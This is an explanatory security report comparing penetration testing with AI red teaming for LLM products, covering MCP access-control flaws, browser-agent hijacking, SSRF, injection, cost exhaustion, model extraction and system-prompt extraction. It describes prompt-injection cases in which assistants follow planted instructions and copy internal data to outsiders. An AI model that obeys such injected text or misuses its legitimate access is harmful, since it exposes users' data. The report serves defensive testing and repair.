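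Broken function level authorisation, fifth on the API list, concerns actions instead of records. An ordinary user can call a function meant for administrators, often because the developers hid the button on the web page but didn't block the request on the server. *API 05:2023 — Broken function level authorization* recommends denying all access by default, then granting each function only to the roles that need it. A tester can make a table of roles and functions and try every combination that should be denied.

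Google fixed a flaw of this type in March 2026 in Dialogflow CX, its platform for building customer service chatbots and voice assistants. The function for importing a playbook, which sets out how an agent should conduct a conversation, lacked an authorisation check. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764*, a logged-in user with certain roles could use this function to gain more permissions and potentially take over the customer's whole cloud project.

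### Isolation between customers and between agents

Asana, a maker of work management software, launched a test version of an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could query their projects through an AI assistant. On 4 June it found a bug in the server and took it offline. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's notice to customers that the bug could have exposed information from their domain "to other Asana MCP users". No outside attack had caused the bug. AuthZed, an authorisation software company, attributes the exposure to a logic flaw in the server's access control, which failed to isolate one customer's data from another's.

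TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reported that the exposure lasted about a month. It was limited to the kinds of access each MCP user already had, such as projects, teams and tasks. This may mean that the check on a user's role still worked but the check on their organisation did not. According to a timeline by the security company Adversa AI, Asana notified affected customers directly on 16 June and restored the service the next day. Customers had to reconnect manually.

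The flaw was in a new way of accessing existing data. A company may have tested its website's tenant isolation for years, but those tests don't cover an MCP server that fetches the same records through different code. A leak through an assistant may also be harder to notice than one on a web page, because a model may blend a sentence from another firm's project into a summary, while the project itself would look out of place in a list.

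A second flaw in Dialogflow CX broke the isolation between agents in the same cloud project. *Rogue Agent* (2026), published by the data security company Varonis on 7 July, explains that developers can embed code in an agent's playbook. Google ran this code for all of a project's agents in one shared environment, which the code could alter. Someone with permission to edit one agent's playbook could therefore take control of every agent in the project that used embedded code. That person could then read customers' conversations and make the bots ask for passwords.

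The attacker had permission to edit one agent, so no permission check failed. A customer who granted that permission would reasonably have assumed that it affected only that agent. To find such a flaw, a tester has to establish what a permission makes possible in practice, because neither its name nor the settings page will show this. The customer's logs would not have helped much either, because they did not record the change to the shared environment.

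Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company knew of no customer compromise and that customers did not need to act (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Varonis still advises customers to check past playbook updates for suspicious ones.

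### Requests that a model makes for a user

On an ordinary website, the server that holds the data can usually identify the user making a request. An agent adds intermediaries. When an employee asks the company assistant for a contract, the contract database receives the request from a tool server, which may log in with its own account and not pass on the employee's identity. If that account can read every contract, the database's rules will allow every request, whichever employee made it.

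The tool server is then a confused deputy, using its own legitimate rights for a person who lacks them. The security company Tenable found an example in Dialogflow, where some tools ran under a Google service account with broad permissions across the customer's cloud. A person allowed to edit an agent's tools could use them to run cloud functions that their own account had no permission to run.

The usual remedy is to pass the user's identity to the system that holds the data, so that system applies the user's rights and not the assistant's. Developers can do this by issuing the agent a short-lived credential for each task, limited to what that user may do. This is harder when agents delegate to other agents, because the user's identity can be lost at each handover. OWASP's red teaming exercises for agents include attempts to gain rights through these chains of delegation.

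A deputy can also be wrong about who is giving the order. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, lets the model act in websites where the user is already logged in. In spring 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported a flaw, known as ClaudeBleed, that let any other extension control Claude. Claude for Chrome accepted commands from the claude.ai website without checking which software on the page had sent them. In May, Anthropic responded by limiting software outside the extension to nine fixed tasks.

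Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start those nine tasks. Claude for Chrome began a task when a certain button on claude.ai was clicked, without checking whether a person or a program had clicked it. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that the earlier patch changed which requests could be made without restricting who could make them.

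The Hacker News (2026) reports that three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document with its comments. Anyone who had both Claude for Chrome and another extension able to run on claude.ai was exposed. By default, the user still had to approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 on the ten-point CVSS severity scale. If the user had chosen to let Claude act without asking, the task ran silently, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6.

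Manifold, which reported the problem on 21 May, proposed a one-line fix that would reject simulated clicks. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying weakness under ClaudeBleed and that a complete fix was still pending. Manifold found the same code eight releases later, in the version of 7 July, and The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed the finding. The problem remained unpatched as of 14 July.

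Manifold classified the working attack as indirect prompt injection, which is a little misleading because nobody planted any text. The prompts were Anthropic's own, the model followed them, and the flaw worked the same way whether the user had selected Opus, Sonnet or Fable. The flaw was a failure to authenticate the caller, so more training would not have helped the model resist it.

Anthropic later took the extension out of beta. Its announcement, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, describes a classifier that blocks any action that doesn't match what the user asked for, but doesn't mention forged clicks. The classifier would probably not catch one, because if the software has already accepted a forged click as the user's request to summarise their email, opening the email matches that request.

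In September the company Forever Security demonstrated another way for a malicious extension to take over AI assistants in five browser products, including Claude in Chrome. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026), the extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. It altered the one web page from which each assistant accepted instructions. Google and Microsoft had fixed their versions by then. The evidence for the Claude result comes only from Forever Security, and nobody has reported the method being used in a real attack. Still, three teams in about five months found ways to give Claude in Chrome instructions in the user's name, so tests of any browser agent should separately check whether it verifies the caller's identity.

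### Rules in the system prompt and checks at the gateway

Suppose the company assistant has a tool that fetches salary records, and the system prompt tells the model to use it only at the request of human resources staff. The tool returns any record to any caller. Nothing enforces the company's rule, because the instruction only makes the model more likely to refuse other users.

The model also has no way to authenticate anyone. If an employee types that they work in human resources, the model has only that text as evidence. A developer can add the employee's verified job title to the context to help the model give sensible answers, but the access decision still depends on what the model generates.

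The gateway or tool server that receives the model's tool calls can enforce the rule. Ordinary code looks up the employee's role in the verified session and refuses the call if the role is wrong. The code has to check the details of the call as well as the name of the tool. An employee may be entitled to use the salary tool for their own record, but a call that names a colleague's record is an object-level violation like McHire's. The instruction in the system prompt still helps the model explain to the employee why the request failed.

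In its AI Exchange, a collection of guidance on AI security, OWASP advises testers to bypass the model and send tool calls directly to the gateway. If they test only through the chat window, the model's refusals can hide a missing access check. For example, if the model nearly always refuses to fetch a colleague's salary, testers may stop before a request succeeds and conclude that an unprotected tool is safe. A direct call exposes the gap on the first attempt. The result also remains valid if the company switches models, as long as the gateway doesn't change.

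Testing only the gateway can also miss access control problems. The gateway may correctly refuse calls that a tester sends under an ordinary employee's identity, while the real assistant sends its calls under a shared account with wider rights. It is therefore worth following at least one request from the browser to the database to see which identity the database receives.

### Permissions lost on the way to the index

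Retrieval creates a similar problem with documents. A shared drive keeps an access control list for each file, recording who may open it, but the ingestion pipeline usually reads the drive through an account that can open everything. Unless the pipeline copies each file's list to all of the file's chunks and the retriever applies the list when it searches, a search can return text from files the user isn't allowed to open.

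The copied permissions can also go out of date. If an employee leaves a project on Monday and the index doesn't update until Friday, the assistant can keep quoting the project's files to that person in the meantime. OWASP tells testers to restrict or delete a document at its source, then confirm that the change reaches the index and any cache of earlier search results. It lists permissions that fail to carry over among the faults that red teams will miss if they test only with prompts.

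The direct test is to query the retriever as different users and tenants and compare the results with the permissions in the source system. OWASP treats any unauthorised chunk as a failure, even if the model does not use it, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary. By then the chunk is in the model's context, where it can influence an answer that never quotes it, and the application may have sent it to an outside model provider and logged it.

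The result of an access control test can depend heavily on where the tester measures leaks. In an invented example, a provider's assistant serves many firms from one index. A tester signed in as an employee of one firm runs 200 queries. The retriever returns another firm's text 6 times, and the model repeats that text in its answer once.

| What the tester examines | Breaches in 200 queries | Rate |
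|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answers | 1 | 0.5% |
| The retriever's results | 6 | 3% |

There were six breaches of tenant isolation, and a single one is enough to fail the system, even though 0.5 per cent might seem a good result to someone used to attack success rates. In the other five cases, the model may have left the text out only because it was irrelevant to the question. The text could still appear in an answer if the question were worded differently or the model were updated.

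If the tester had run only 50 of these queries, chosen at random, they would have had a 75 per cent chance of missing the one bad answer, but only about a 17 per cent chance of missing all six bad retrievals.

The two measurements also lead to different repairs. A team that sees one bad answer may conclude that the model discloses too much and add a warning to the system prompt, which would leave all six retrieval failures in place. A team that sees the six chunks can look for a common cause. They might all come from files that the provider indexed before it began copying permissions, and reindexing those files would then fix the problem. Searching an unchanged index normally gives the same results each time, so the tester can then repeat the six queries to check whether the text is gone.

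Even 200 queries without a leak would not prove that the isolation works, since the tester may never have asked about the wrongly labelled files. It helps to plant a recognisable document in each tenant's collection and search for it from the other tenants' accounts, and to read the code that applies the filter.

An AI red team can also try to exploit the same weakness. In OWASP's exercise, the team signs in with few rights and tries to obtain content that belongs to a more privileged user or another tenant, both by asking for it and through instructions planted in documents. This shows how much of the exposed text an attacker could get the assistant to reveal, but it should not be used to decide whether the retriever passes.

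### Misusing rights that an agent legitimately holds

An agent can do serious harm even when every access check works. Willison (2025) summarises a demonstration against Atlassian's MCP server that the security company Cato Networks published in June 2025. An outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee asks an AI assistant to deal with the ticket, the assistant follows the hidden instructions using the employee's access. It can then copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

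The employee was allowed to read the internal data and reply to the ticket, so the server correctly accepted both requests. Passing the user's identity through to the server would not have prevented this, because the identity was correct. The assistant was still a confused deputy, but the outsider was now using the employee's rights through it instead of those of a shared account. A penetration tester who looked only for requests that the server wrongly accepted could examine the whole exchange and find nothing to report.

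The underlying design problem is excessive agency. A slide deck by the software company Timeplus on OWASP's 2025 list divides this into excess tools, permissions and autonomy, each of which a developer can reduce. In the ticket example, the company could give the assistant access only to the ticket and the public help pages, or require an employee to approve any reply that an outsider will see.

Excess permissions contributed to a similar case involving GitHub, the code-hosting service. Text planted in a public discussion led an agent to put private information into a public proposal for a code change. AuthZed attributes the leak to untrusted text combined with an overly broad access token. The agent could not have disclosed private information if its token had been limited to the public project. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, traced a comparable risk on Google's Vertex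 AI platform to the permissions that deployed agents received by default.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, says in OWASP's announcement of the 2026 ranking that excessive agency is the risk on which expert judgement and incident records agree most clearly. That gives it firmer support than prompt injection, which experts ranked first but which did not rank first in the incident records. But the two categories overlap. In both the Atlassian and GitHub cases, the bad instruction came from injected text, and the agent's permissions determined the damage.

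Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, separates implementation bugs, which vendors fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch changes. This distinction corresponds well to the one between penetration testing and AI red teaming. But Borah goes too far in claiming that the year's patches to browser agents did not reduce exposure. Anthropic's limit of nine tasks left the caller unverified, but it did stop other extensions from giving Claude arbitrary instructions.

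Penetration testers check whether someone can bypass access controls, while AI red teams check whether someone can lead an agent to misuse its legitimate access. Identifying misuse requires judging what the access was meant for, which access rules rarely specify. For example, a sales manager may have permission to email every customer. If the manager asks the agent to email one customer and it emails all of them, the server will allow it, and testers can detect the failure only by comparing the action with the request.

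Software can make part of that comparison while the agent runs. Anthropic's classifier for Claude in Chrome attempts this, and the company has published results from testing it against attacks supplied by professional red-teamers. Without extra safeguards, 3.8 per cent of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded. With the classifier and a separate scan of incoming web content, none succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, using attacks it already knew about, and they cover hostile web content but not cases where an agent misunderstands an honest request. The results still suggest that checking purpose as well as permission can prevent harm that the server would have allowed.

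When a team plans to do both kinds of testing, it makes sense to test the enforcement first. If the gateway accepts every call, the red team will be measuring how often an agent with unlimited rights misuses them, and will have to repeat the work once someone fixes the gateway.

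## API exploitation

An authorized caller can still send an API input that its developers did not expect. In API exploitation, testers look for such requests, for example a web address that makes a server send requests to the company's internal network, or a search term that a database runs as a command. AI products share these flaws with other software. APIs that serve models have two further problems, because every answer costs money to produce and reveals a little about the model.

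### Three interfaces and their assumptions

The company assistant depends on at least three kinds of API, and a different mistaken assumption tends to cause trouble in each.

The application's own API accepts the employee's messages and uploaded files, usually with settings that the web page fills in, such as which model to use, and returns the model's answer. Developers make a mistake if they assume that every request comes from their web page, because anyone with an account can write one by hand. If only the page limits the length of a message, a request written by hand can exceed that limit.

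The model provider's API accepts the whole context, some settings such as the maximum answer length, and the key that identifies the paying customer. It returns text or a tool call, a count of the tokens used and, with some providers, the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A caller may want to run up someone else's bill or collect enough answers to copy the model, so it is risky to assume that callers want the answers for their own sake and at the pace of an ordinary product.

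A tool API accepts a function name and arguments, and returns a result that goes into the model's context. An MCP server also lists its tools, with a description of each and the arguments it takes. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) traces the weak authentication of many MCP servers to the protocol's origins. Its designers mainly planned for servers on the user's own computer, where the operating system restricts access. Servers on the internet came later, and the specification leaves OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access without sharing a password, optional. Anyone who can put text in the model's context can also influence the arguments it writes, which a developer may trust because they came from a model.

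### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider gets a server to send a request that the outsider could not send directly. Suppose the company assistant has a tool that runs inside the company's network and summarises web pages. If the tool accepts any address, an outsider can use it to fetch a page from the payroll server, which a firewall blocks outsiders from reaching. On a cloud server, a common target is the metadata service, an internal address where programs can get temporary credentials for the company's cloud account.

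SSRF is older than language models, but AI products create many openings for it because they fetch so much material for users. OWASP advises testers to look for it in the ingestion pipeline too, including the software that reads PDF and Office files. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, a malicious server can also direct an MCP client to machines on the user's own network, because the client may fetch several addresses that the server supplies during login.

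*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw that Microsoft's AI red team found in an application that used generative AI to process videos. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program. The team scanned the services behind the application and uploaded a specially made video file. The flaw allowed such a file to expose details of internal resources in the API's response, and an attacker could potentially have used the flaw to gain further privileges.

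The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment, where it could not reach network resources. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation limits the damage from any undiscovered ones.

The weakness was in the video software, not in the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that AI red teams should test whole systems. An attack that works on a model alone may fail against the finished product, and a team that ignores the filters, databases and cloud resources around the model will probably miss exploitable flaws. The researchers base this advice on their experience of more than 80 operations, not on a count of their findings. The paper's other four case studies concern the behaviour of models, such as gender bias in generated images.

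SSRF can be hard to confirm from outside, because the server may not show what it fetched. Padilla tested a document-processing server whose fetching tool accepted any address. The server took 11.9 seconds to respond when given the address of the cloud metadata service, but 0.3 seconds for an address that led nowhere. Padilla infers that the server could reach the metadata service and that cloud credentials were therefore accessible. The delay suggests that the server tried the address, but a metadata service normally answers almost at once, so the server may have been waiting for a connection that never succeeded. A penetration tester working with the server's owner could check the network logs to see whether it connected.

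The maintainer fixed the flaw by restricting the tool to a list of approved sites. A tool that has to fetch pages from any site can't use such a list, but it can refuse to connect to internal addresses. It has to check the address it actually connects to, because a domain name can point to a harmless address during the check and an internal one a moment later. Firewall rules that stop the tool from reaching internal machines provide a second barrier.

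### Injection into databases and shells

Padilla found that an MCP server for searching a collection of documents pasted the search text straight into a database query, which allowed SQL injection. Parameterised queries would have prevented this. A test query produced a much larger response than an ordinary search, which confirmed the flaw without Padilla having to read any documents. The maintainer has released a patch.

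Shell injection is the equivalent of SQL injection for operating system commands. Many tools are thin wrappers around an existing command-line program. The easiest way to write one is to build the command as text and pass it to the shell, the program that interprets commands. If an argument contains characters that the shell reads as the start of a new command, the shell runs that command as well. The remedy, similar to a parameterised query, is for the tool to start the program directly and pass each argument separately, so that no shell interprets the text.

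*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a shell injection vulnerability in Bytebot, a popular open-source agent that operates a desktop inside a container, an environment partly isolated from the rest of the machine. Bytebot's tool for writing files inserted the file's destination into a command that ran with administrator rights, so anyone who could influence that destination could take full control of the container. The problem was visible only in the tool's code, not in its description.

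The model makes the outcome of such an attack less predictable. It may call a different tool than intended, since Bytebot has 16 tools with overlapping purposes, or it may rewrite an argument that looks malicious. Testers should therefore also call the tool directly, as with access checks. Testing through the model then shows whether someone who controls only text can reach the flaw.

### Unsafe handling of model output

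Bugcrowd, a security testing company, describes improper output handling as passing a model's output to other software without validating it. Developers who distrust text from strangers may still trust output from their own company's model, even when the model produced it using a stranger's document. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input will produce arbitrary output.

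The consequences depend on which program receives the model's output. A browser may run part of an answer as a script with the rights of the logged-in user, an attack known as cross-site scripting. A terminal, the text window in which programmers run commands, treats some invisible characters as instructions to move the cursor or overwrite earlier lines, so hostile output could hide what a coding agent has done. An interpreter executes whatever code it receives, so a data analysis assistant that runs the model's code to draw a chart will also run anything else in that code. Links and images in an answer can also carry private data out of the application.

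For a browser, the application can encode the answer so that any code appears as plain text, or allow only a few harmless kinds of formatting. For a terminal, it can remove the control characters. An interpreter is there to run code, so the developer has to confine it rather than clean the text, giving it no credentials, no network access unless the task needs it, and limited time and memory.

A tester can check all of this by temporarily replacing the model with a program that returns chosen text, instead of persuading the model to misbehave. An AI red team would still want to know how easily an outsider could make the real model produce such text, since that affects how urgent the repair is.

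Improper output handling fell further than any other risk in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Invicti. It had been fifth, and SC Media reports that it is now last of the ten. The list ranks risks against one another, so the fall doesn't show that developers have fixed the problem.

### How common the flaws are in MCP servers

Developers have published tens of thousands of MCP servers as open source, so researchers can search for these flaws on a large scale. The results vary greatly with the method.

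Some studies relied mainly on automated analysis of source code. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined a general-purpose scanner with one made for MCP. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) examined popular servers written in Python. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) used existing scanners on a much larger collection and checked a sample of the alerts by hand.

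Other teams did more to confirm their findings. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, used AI agents to find and filter possible flaws before reviewing some of them by hand. Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only after their software led an AI agent to trigger it. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, reproduced the reported effects in isolated virtual machines. Padilla sent requests to servers running on the internet.

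| Study | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | 7.2% had general vulnerabilities |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python servers | 86% had at least one weakness |
| Chen and colleagues | 64,611 servers | Scanners called 96.89% risky, but fewer than half of the sampled alerts were correct |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 code repositories | 93 of 2,287 sampled alerts were exploitable flaws |
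| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | 106 previously unknown flaws, all confirmed |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers, of which they checked 100 closely | 124 of 150 reports on the 100 servers confirmed |
| Padilla | 414 servers on the internet | 68 reportable flaws |

Much of the gap between 7.2 and 86 per cent probably comes from what the researchers counted. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, missing authorisation and missing authentication made up about 46 per cent of nearly 16,000 findings. A server that only the user's own programs can reach may not need a login, and Oliveira and Fiser chose not to count missing authentication. Kumar and colleagues also used Claude to draft 54 of their search queries. They checked that the queries ran properly, but a query that does can still flag harmless code.

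In Oliveira and Fiser's study, an AI agent reported 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 to another agent, which kept 438. Manual review confirmed only 93, or 4.1 per cent of the sample. SQL injection was the most common type, followed by flaws that let an attacker run code remotely and by path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the intended folder.

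From this they estimate that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories contain exploitable flaws. They reached their central figure of about 770 by applying the 4.1 per cent to the 19,000 repositories, but that percentage is a share of alerts. Applied to the 15,000 alerts, it gives about 610 flaws, in fewer than 610 repositories if some contain several. But the estimate may also leave out real flaws, because nobody reviewed the 1,849 alerts that the last agent rejected.

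Zha and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 100 servers. Precision, the share of a scanner's reports that were correct, ranged from zero to 82.67 per cent. The scanner that scored zero, made by Cisco, produced only two reports and mainly checked whether each tool's code matched its description, so its score is weak evidence of how it performs in general. Precision was 19 per cent for Semgrep, a conventional code scanner, and about half for a language model reading the code without further help.

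SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own system, scored highest, but it missed some flaws in exchange for its precision. Tencent's scanner found 43 confirmed flaws that SCAN-MCP did not report. When Zha and colleagues switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, it reported 44 more real flaws and another 325 suspected flaws that they could not confirm. A team protecting one server might accept the extra work of checking these reports, but it would be too much for a researcher scanning ten thousand servers.

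SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports from its whole collection. Zha and colleagues warn against using this number to measure how common vulnerabilities are. The 82.67 per cent figure may not apply to the full set of reports, because reports involving several tools made up 31 per cent of that set but only 13 per cent of the reports checked by hand.

Those reports concern flaws that appear only when tools are combined. In one example from the paper, a server has one tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, and another that writes files. The first tool checks the text of a command but not the contents of a file that the command runs, so dangerous commands can get past the check in a file written by the second tool. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 such combinations on nine of the 100 servers. When they used only the last tool in each combination, the harmful effect never occurred, so a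 tester who examines tools one at a time would miss these flaws.

Even the studies that confirmed their findings are hard to reconcile. Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 flaws on 100 servers, while Sun and colleagues confirmed 106 in almost 40,000 repositories. Sun and colleagues looked only for new cases of shell injection, SSRF and path traversal, excluded tools whose purpose is to run commands, and required an AI agent to trigger the flaw in response to text. Zha and colleagues included other categories and allowed the attacker to call tools directly. Their figure is more relevant to a server that strangers can reach. Sun and colleagues' figure is more relevant to a server that only an agent calls, though it is certainly an undercount.

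Padilla tested live servers, so the results include configuration mistakes that are not visible in source code. Of the tested servers, 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, though some of these used other credentials. The tests also excluded servers that rejected the scanner with an authentication error, which raises the percentage. Padilla reports how many servers offered tools without any credential for only one scan, in which 106 of 464 (about 23 per cent) did. Padilla worked alone and had not yet measured the scanner's error rate, so the 68 flaws confirmed by manual checks are firmer evidence than the scanner's totals for each category.

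Public vulnerability records cover only a small part of MCP vulnerabilities. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and found that, as of February 2026, only 24 described genuine MCP vulnerabilities. Sun and colleagues later obtained 67 CVE numbers from a single project, so the number of records evidently depends on how hard people look for vulnerabilities.

A company choosing an MCP server can't treat any of these percentages as the probability that the server is vulnerable. Scanner alerts are useful leads, preferably when they come from more than one scanner, but someone has to reproduce the effect in a test environment before reporting a flaw. A clean scan is weak evidence of safety, because Sun and colleagues found that two earlier MCP scanners missed between 64 and 73 per cent of the flaws in their comparison.

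### Resource exhaustion

Attackers have long tried to overwhelm websites with traffic. They can do similar damage to a language model application with far fewer requests, because one request can take hundreds of times as much computation as another. OWASP calls this risk unbounded consumption and moved it from tenth to sixth place in 2026. Its new description, as Invicti quotes it, refers to "disproportionately expensive computation at negligible cost" to the attacker.

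Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and an application allows each account 60 requests an hour. The application's agent runs the model 20 times for one request, with 200,000 tokens of context each time.

| | Short question | Very long document | Agent task with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,000 | 200,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Output tokens | 300 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
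| Cost of one request | $0.005 | $0.60 | $8.20 |
| Cost of 60 requests | $0.30 | $36 | $492 |

All three users stay within the limit, but the agent tasks cost 1,640 times as much as the short questions. Ten free accounts sending such tasks could cost the company almost $5,000 an hour, while the attacker would pay almost nothing. Discounts for repeated context would reduce the bill, but the limit would still not be based on cost.

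A limit on tokens works better. With 100,000 tokens an hour, a user could ask all 60 short questions, which need 78,000 tokens, and no account could cost more than $1 an hour. The application has to enforce the limit before every run of the model, including each step of an agent's task, and reserve enough tokens for the longest answer it allows. Otherwise, the company would find out about the expense only after paying for it. But an honest user with a very long contract would also exceed the limit, so a company may need to offer larger allowances to customers it knows.

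OWASP also calls for spending caps and for circuit breakers, which stop an agent automatically when it uses too much. A cap on the company's total spending limits its losses, but an attacker who reaches the cap shuts the service down for everyone. Caps on individual accounts should therefore be much lower. Someone who steals the company's provider key can call the provider directly and bypass all the application's limits, so only a cap set with the provider will limit what the thief can spend.

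Testing these limits can cause the loss they are meant to prevent. Padilla left denial-of-service tests out of the study for ethical reasons. In an authorised test, the parties can agree on a maximum cost and temporarily lower the caps, then check that the application stops when it reaches them. A penetration tester usually reports a missing or misplaced limit. An AI red team may also report how easily ordinary-looking text leads a model into very long reasoning or an agent into needless loops.

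### Model extraction and distillation

Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters (its internal numbers) or to build a copy that behaves similarly. OWASP notes that attackers can use a copy to develop attacks on the original. They can experiment on the copy as often as they like without the provider noticing.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that an ordinary API could reveal some of the actual parameters. Just before a model chooses its next token, it has condensed the context into a list of *d* numbers, **h**. Its final layer multiplies this list by a table of parameters, **W**, to give a score for each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary:

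**z** = **Wh**

*V* is usually much larger than *d*; it may be 100,000 when *d* is a few thousand. Every list of scores **z** is a mixture of the same *d* columns of **W**, whatever the prompt. If *d* were 2, any third list of scores would normally be a mixture of the first two. An outsider can learn *d*, which the provider may have kept secret, by collecting more than *d* lists and counting how many are independent. The same lists reveal **W**, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

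OpenAI's API did not return complete lists of token scores, but callers could reconstruct them by combining two of its features. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also determined the hidden dimension, *d*, of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. The final layer is a small part of a model and cannot answer questions by itself, but the attack recovered exact, unpublished information from commercial models. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

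Distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than its parameters. A developer collects a large model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the major providers' terms generally forbid customers from building competing models this way. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

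The numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, and they do not measure how much the other models improved as a result. Limits on single accounts give little protection, because the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each and a legitimate business customer could easily make more than that.

Changing the API worked against the 2024 attack because callers did not need that combination of features. The same approach does not work against distillation, which depends on the model's answers, and providers cannot remove those. They can look for coordinated behaviour across accounts, check customers' identities and withhold the model's detailed reasoning, though each measure also inconveniences honest customers. A red team could test the monitoring by spreading an agreed number of requests over several accounts and seeing whether the provider notices. Training a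 full copy of the model would cost far more and is seldom necessary to show that the monitoring failed.

### What each discipline tries to prove

A penetration tester examining an API tries to run code on the server, make calls the account should not be allowed to make, or stop the service. An AI red team checks what the API reveals about the model and whether the product's safeguards still work when someone uses the API directly.

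OWASP advises testers to send their inputs to the system's API, not straight to the model, so that the test includes the filters used in production. Testing the model directly can exaggerate the risk to ordinary users. Testing through the web page can understate it, because some safeguards may exist only in the page.

Suppose a red team tests a homework assistant by sending the same 500 requests for harmful material through three routes. Two requests succeed through the web page, 35 through the application's API, and 40 through the provider's API, without the developer's system prompt or filters. The closeness of the last two results suggests that the server adds little protection and that most of the safeguards are in the page, where a pupil who can write a request by hand can bypass them. The developer can move the page's checks to the server and repeat the test. If only about 2 requests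 then succeed through the application's API, the checks work there too, even though the model has not changed.

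## Data exposure

The company assistant holds confidential information in its system prompt, document index, saved notes and logs. The model also retains some of its training text. Data exposure testing looks for ways any of this could reach someone who should not have it. Many leaks come from access control and API flaws, but a model can also include confidential information in an answer even when every check on the request has worked.

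### Proving a leak

A penetration tester has to show that an unauthorised person can obtain real information, while handling as little of it as possible. One or two records are normally enough. The tester can mask the names in the report and estimate the total number of exposed records without downloading them all, as the researchers did at McHire.

An AI red team also estimates how readily the model discloses information and whether the disclosure harms the people it concerns. For example, a model trained on an old web page that lists a private person's home address might give the address to any stranger who asks. This breaks no access rule, so a penetration tester may have nothing to report, but the person could still be harassed.

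AI red teams and penetration testers both have to check that apparently leaked data is real. A model asked for a customer's record can invent a convincing name, address and account number that match nobody. Getting the same answer twice is weak evidence, because a model can repeat an invention. The tester needs to compare the output with the source, such as the system prompt on file or the retriever's log. An invented record is not a leak, but a red team may still report it, because a false accusation in the record can hurt a real person with that name.

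A canary is a unique fake record that the system's owner plants where a leak might start, such as a contract with a fictional supplier and a random reference of 12 letters and digits. There are about 4.7 billion billion possible references (36¹²), so a model that outputs the right one almost certainly did not guess it. A penetration tester can use the canary to prove access without reading anyone's real data, and a red team can count how many of several hundred attempts disclose it. If the system prompt, the wiki and the logs each contain a different canary, the leaked reference also shows where the leak began.

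The canary's absence from the assistant's output proves much less than its presence. The retriever may never have fetched the fake contract, or the model may have summarised it and left out the canary. The contract should also contain a few distinctive facts that a summary would keep, such as an odd delivery term. Testers also need to keep their notes off the company's shared drive, or the assistant may find the canary there.

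### Hidden context

OWASP's 2026 list renamed "system prompt leakage" as "hidden context exposure" and moved it from seventh to eighth place. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* explains that the new category covers everything in the context that the developer did not mean users to see. This includes the system prompt, retrieved policy documents and descriptions of the tools the model can call. The wider name suits agents better because the description of a payment tool, with the arguments it accepts, may be more useful to an attacker than instructions about the assistant's tone.

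A model must process the hidden text to use it, so it can also repeat, translate or summarise that text. An instruction to keep the text secret only makes disclosure less likely. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), Qi, Zhang and colleagues obtained the system prompt of every custom GPT they tried (custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and files). An outsider can also infer a rule without seeing its wording, for example by noticing that a shop's assistant never offers a discount above 15 per cent.

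OWASP tells developers, in a passage that Invicti quotes, to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". Even a model that refuses to disclose its prompt in 99.9 per cent of independent attempts has a more than 99 per cent chance of disclosing it at least once in 5,000 attempts. One disclosure is enough, because the person who obtains the text can publish it.

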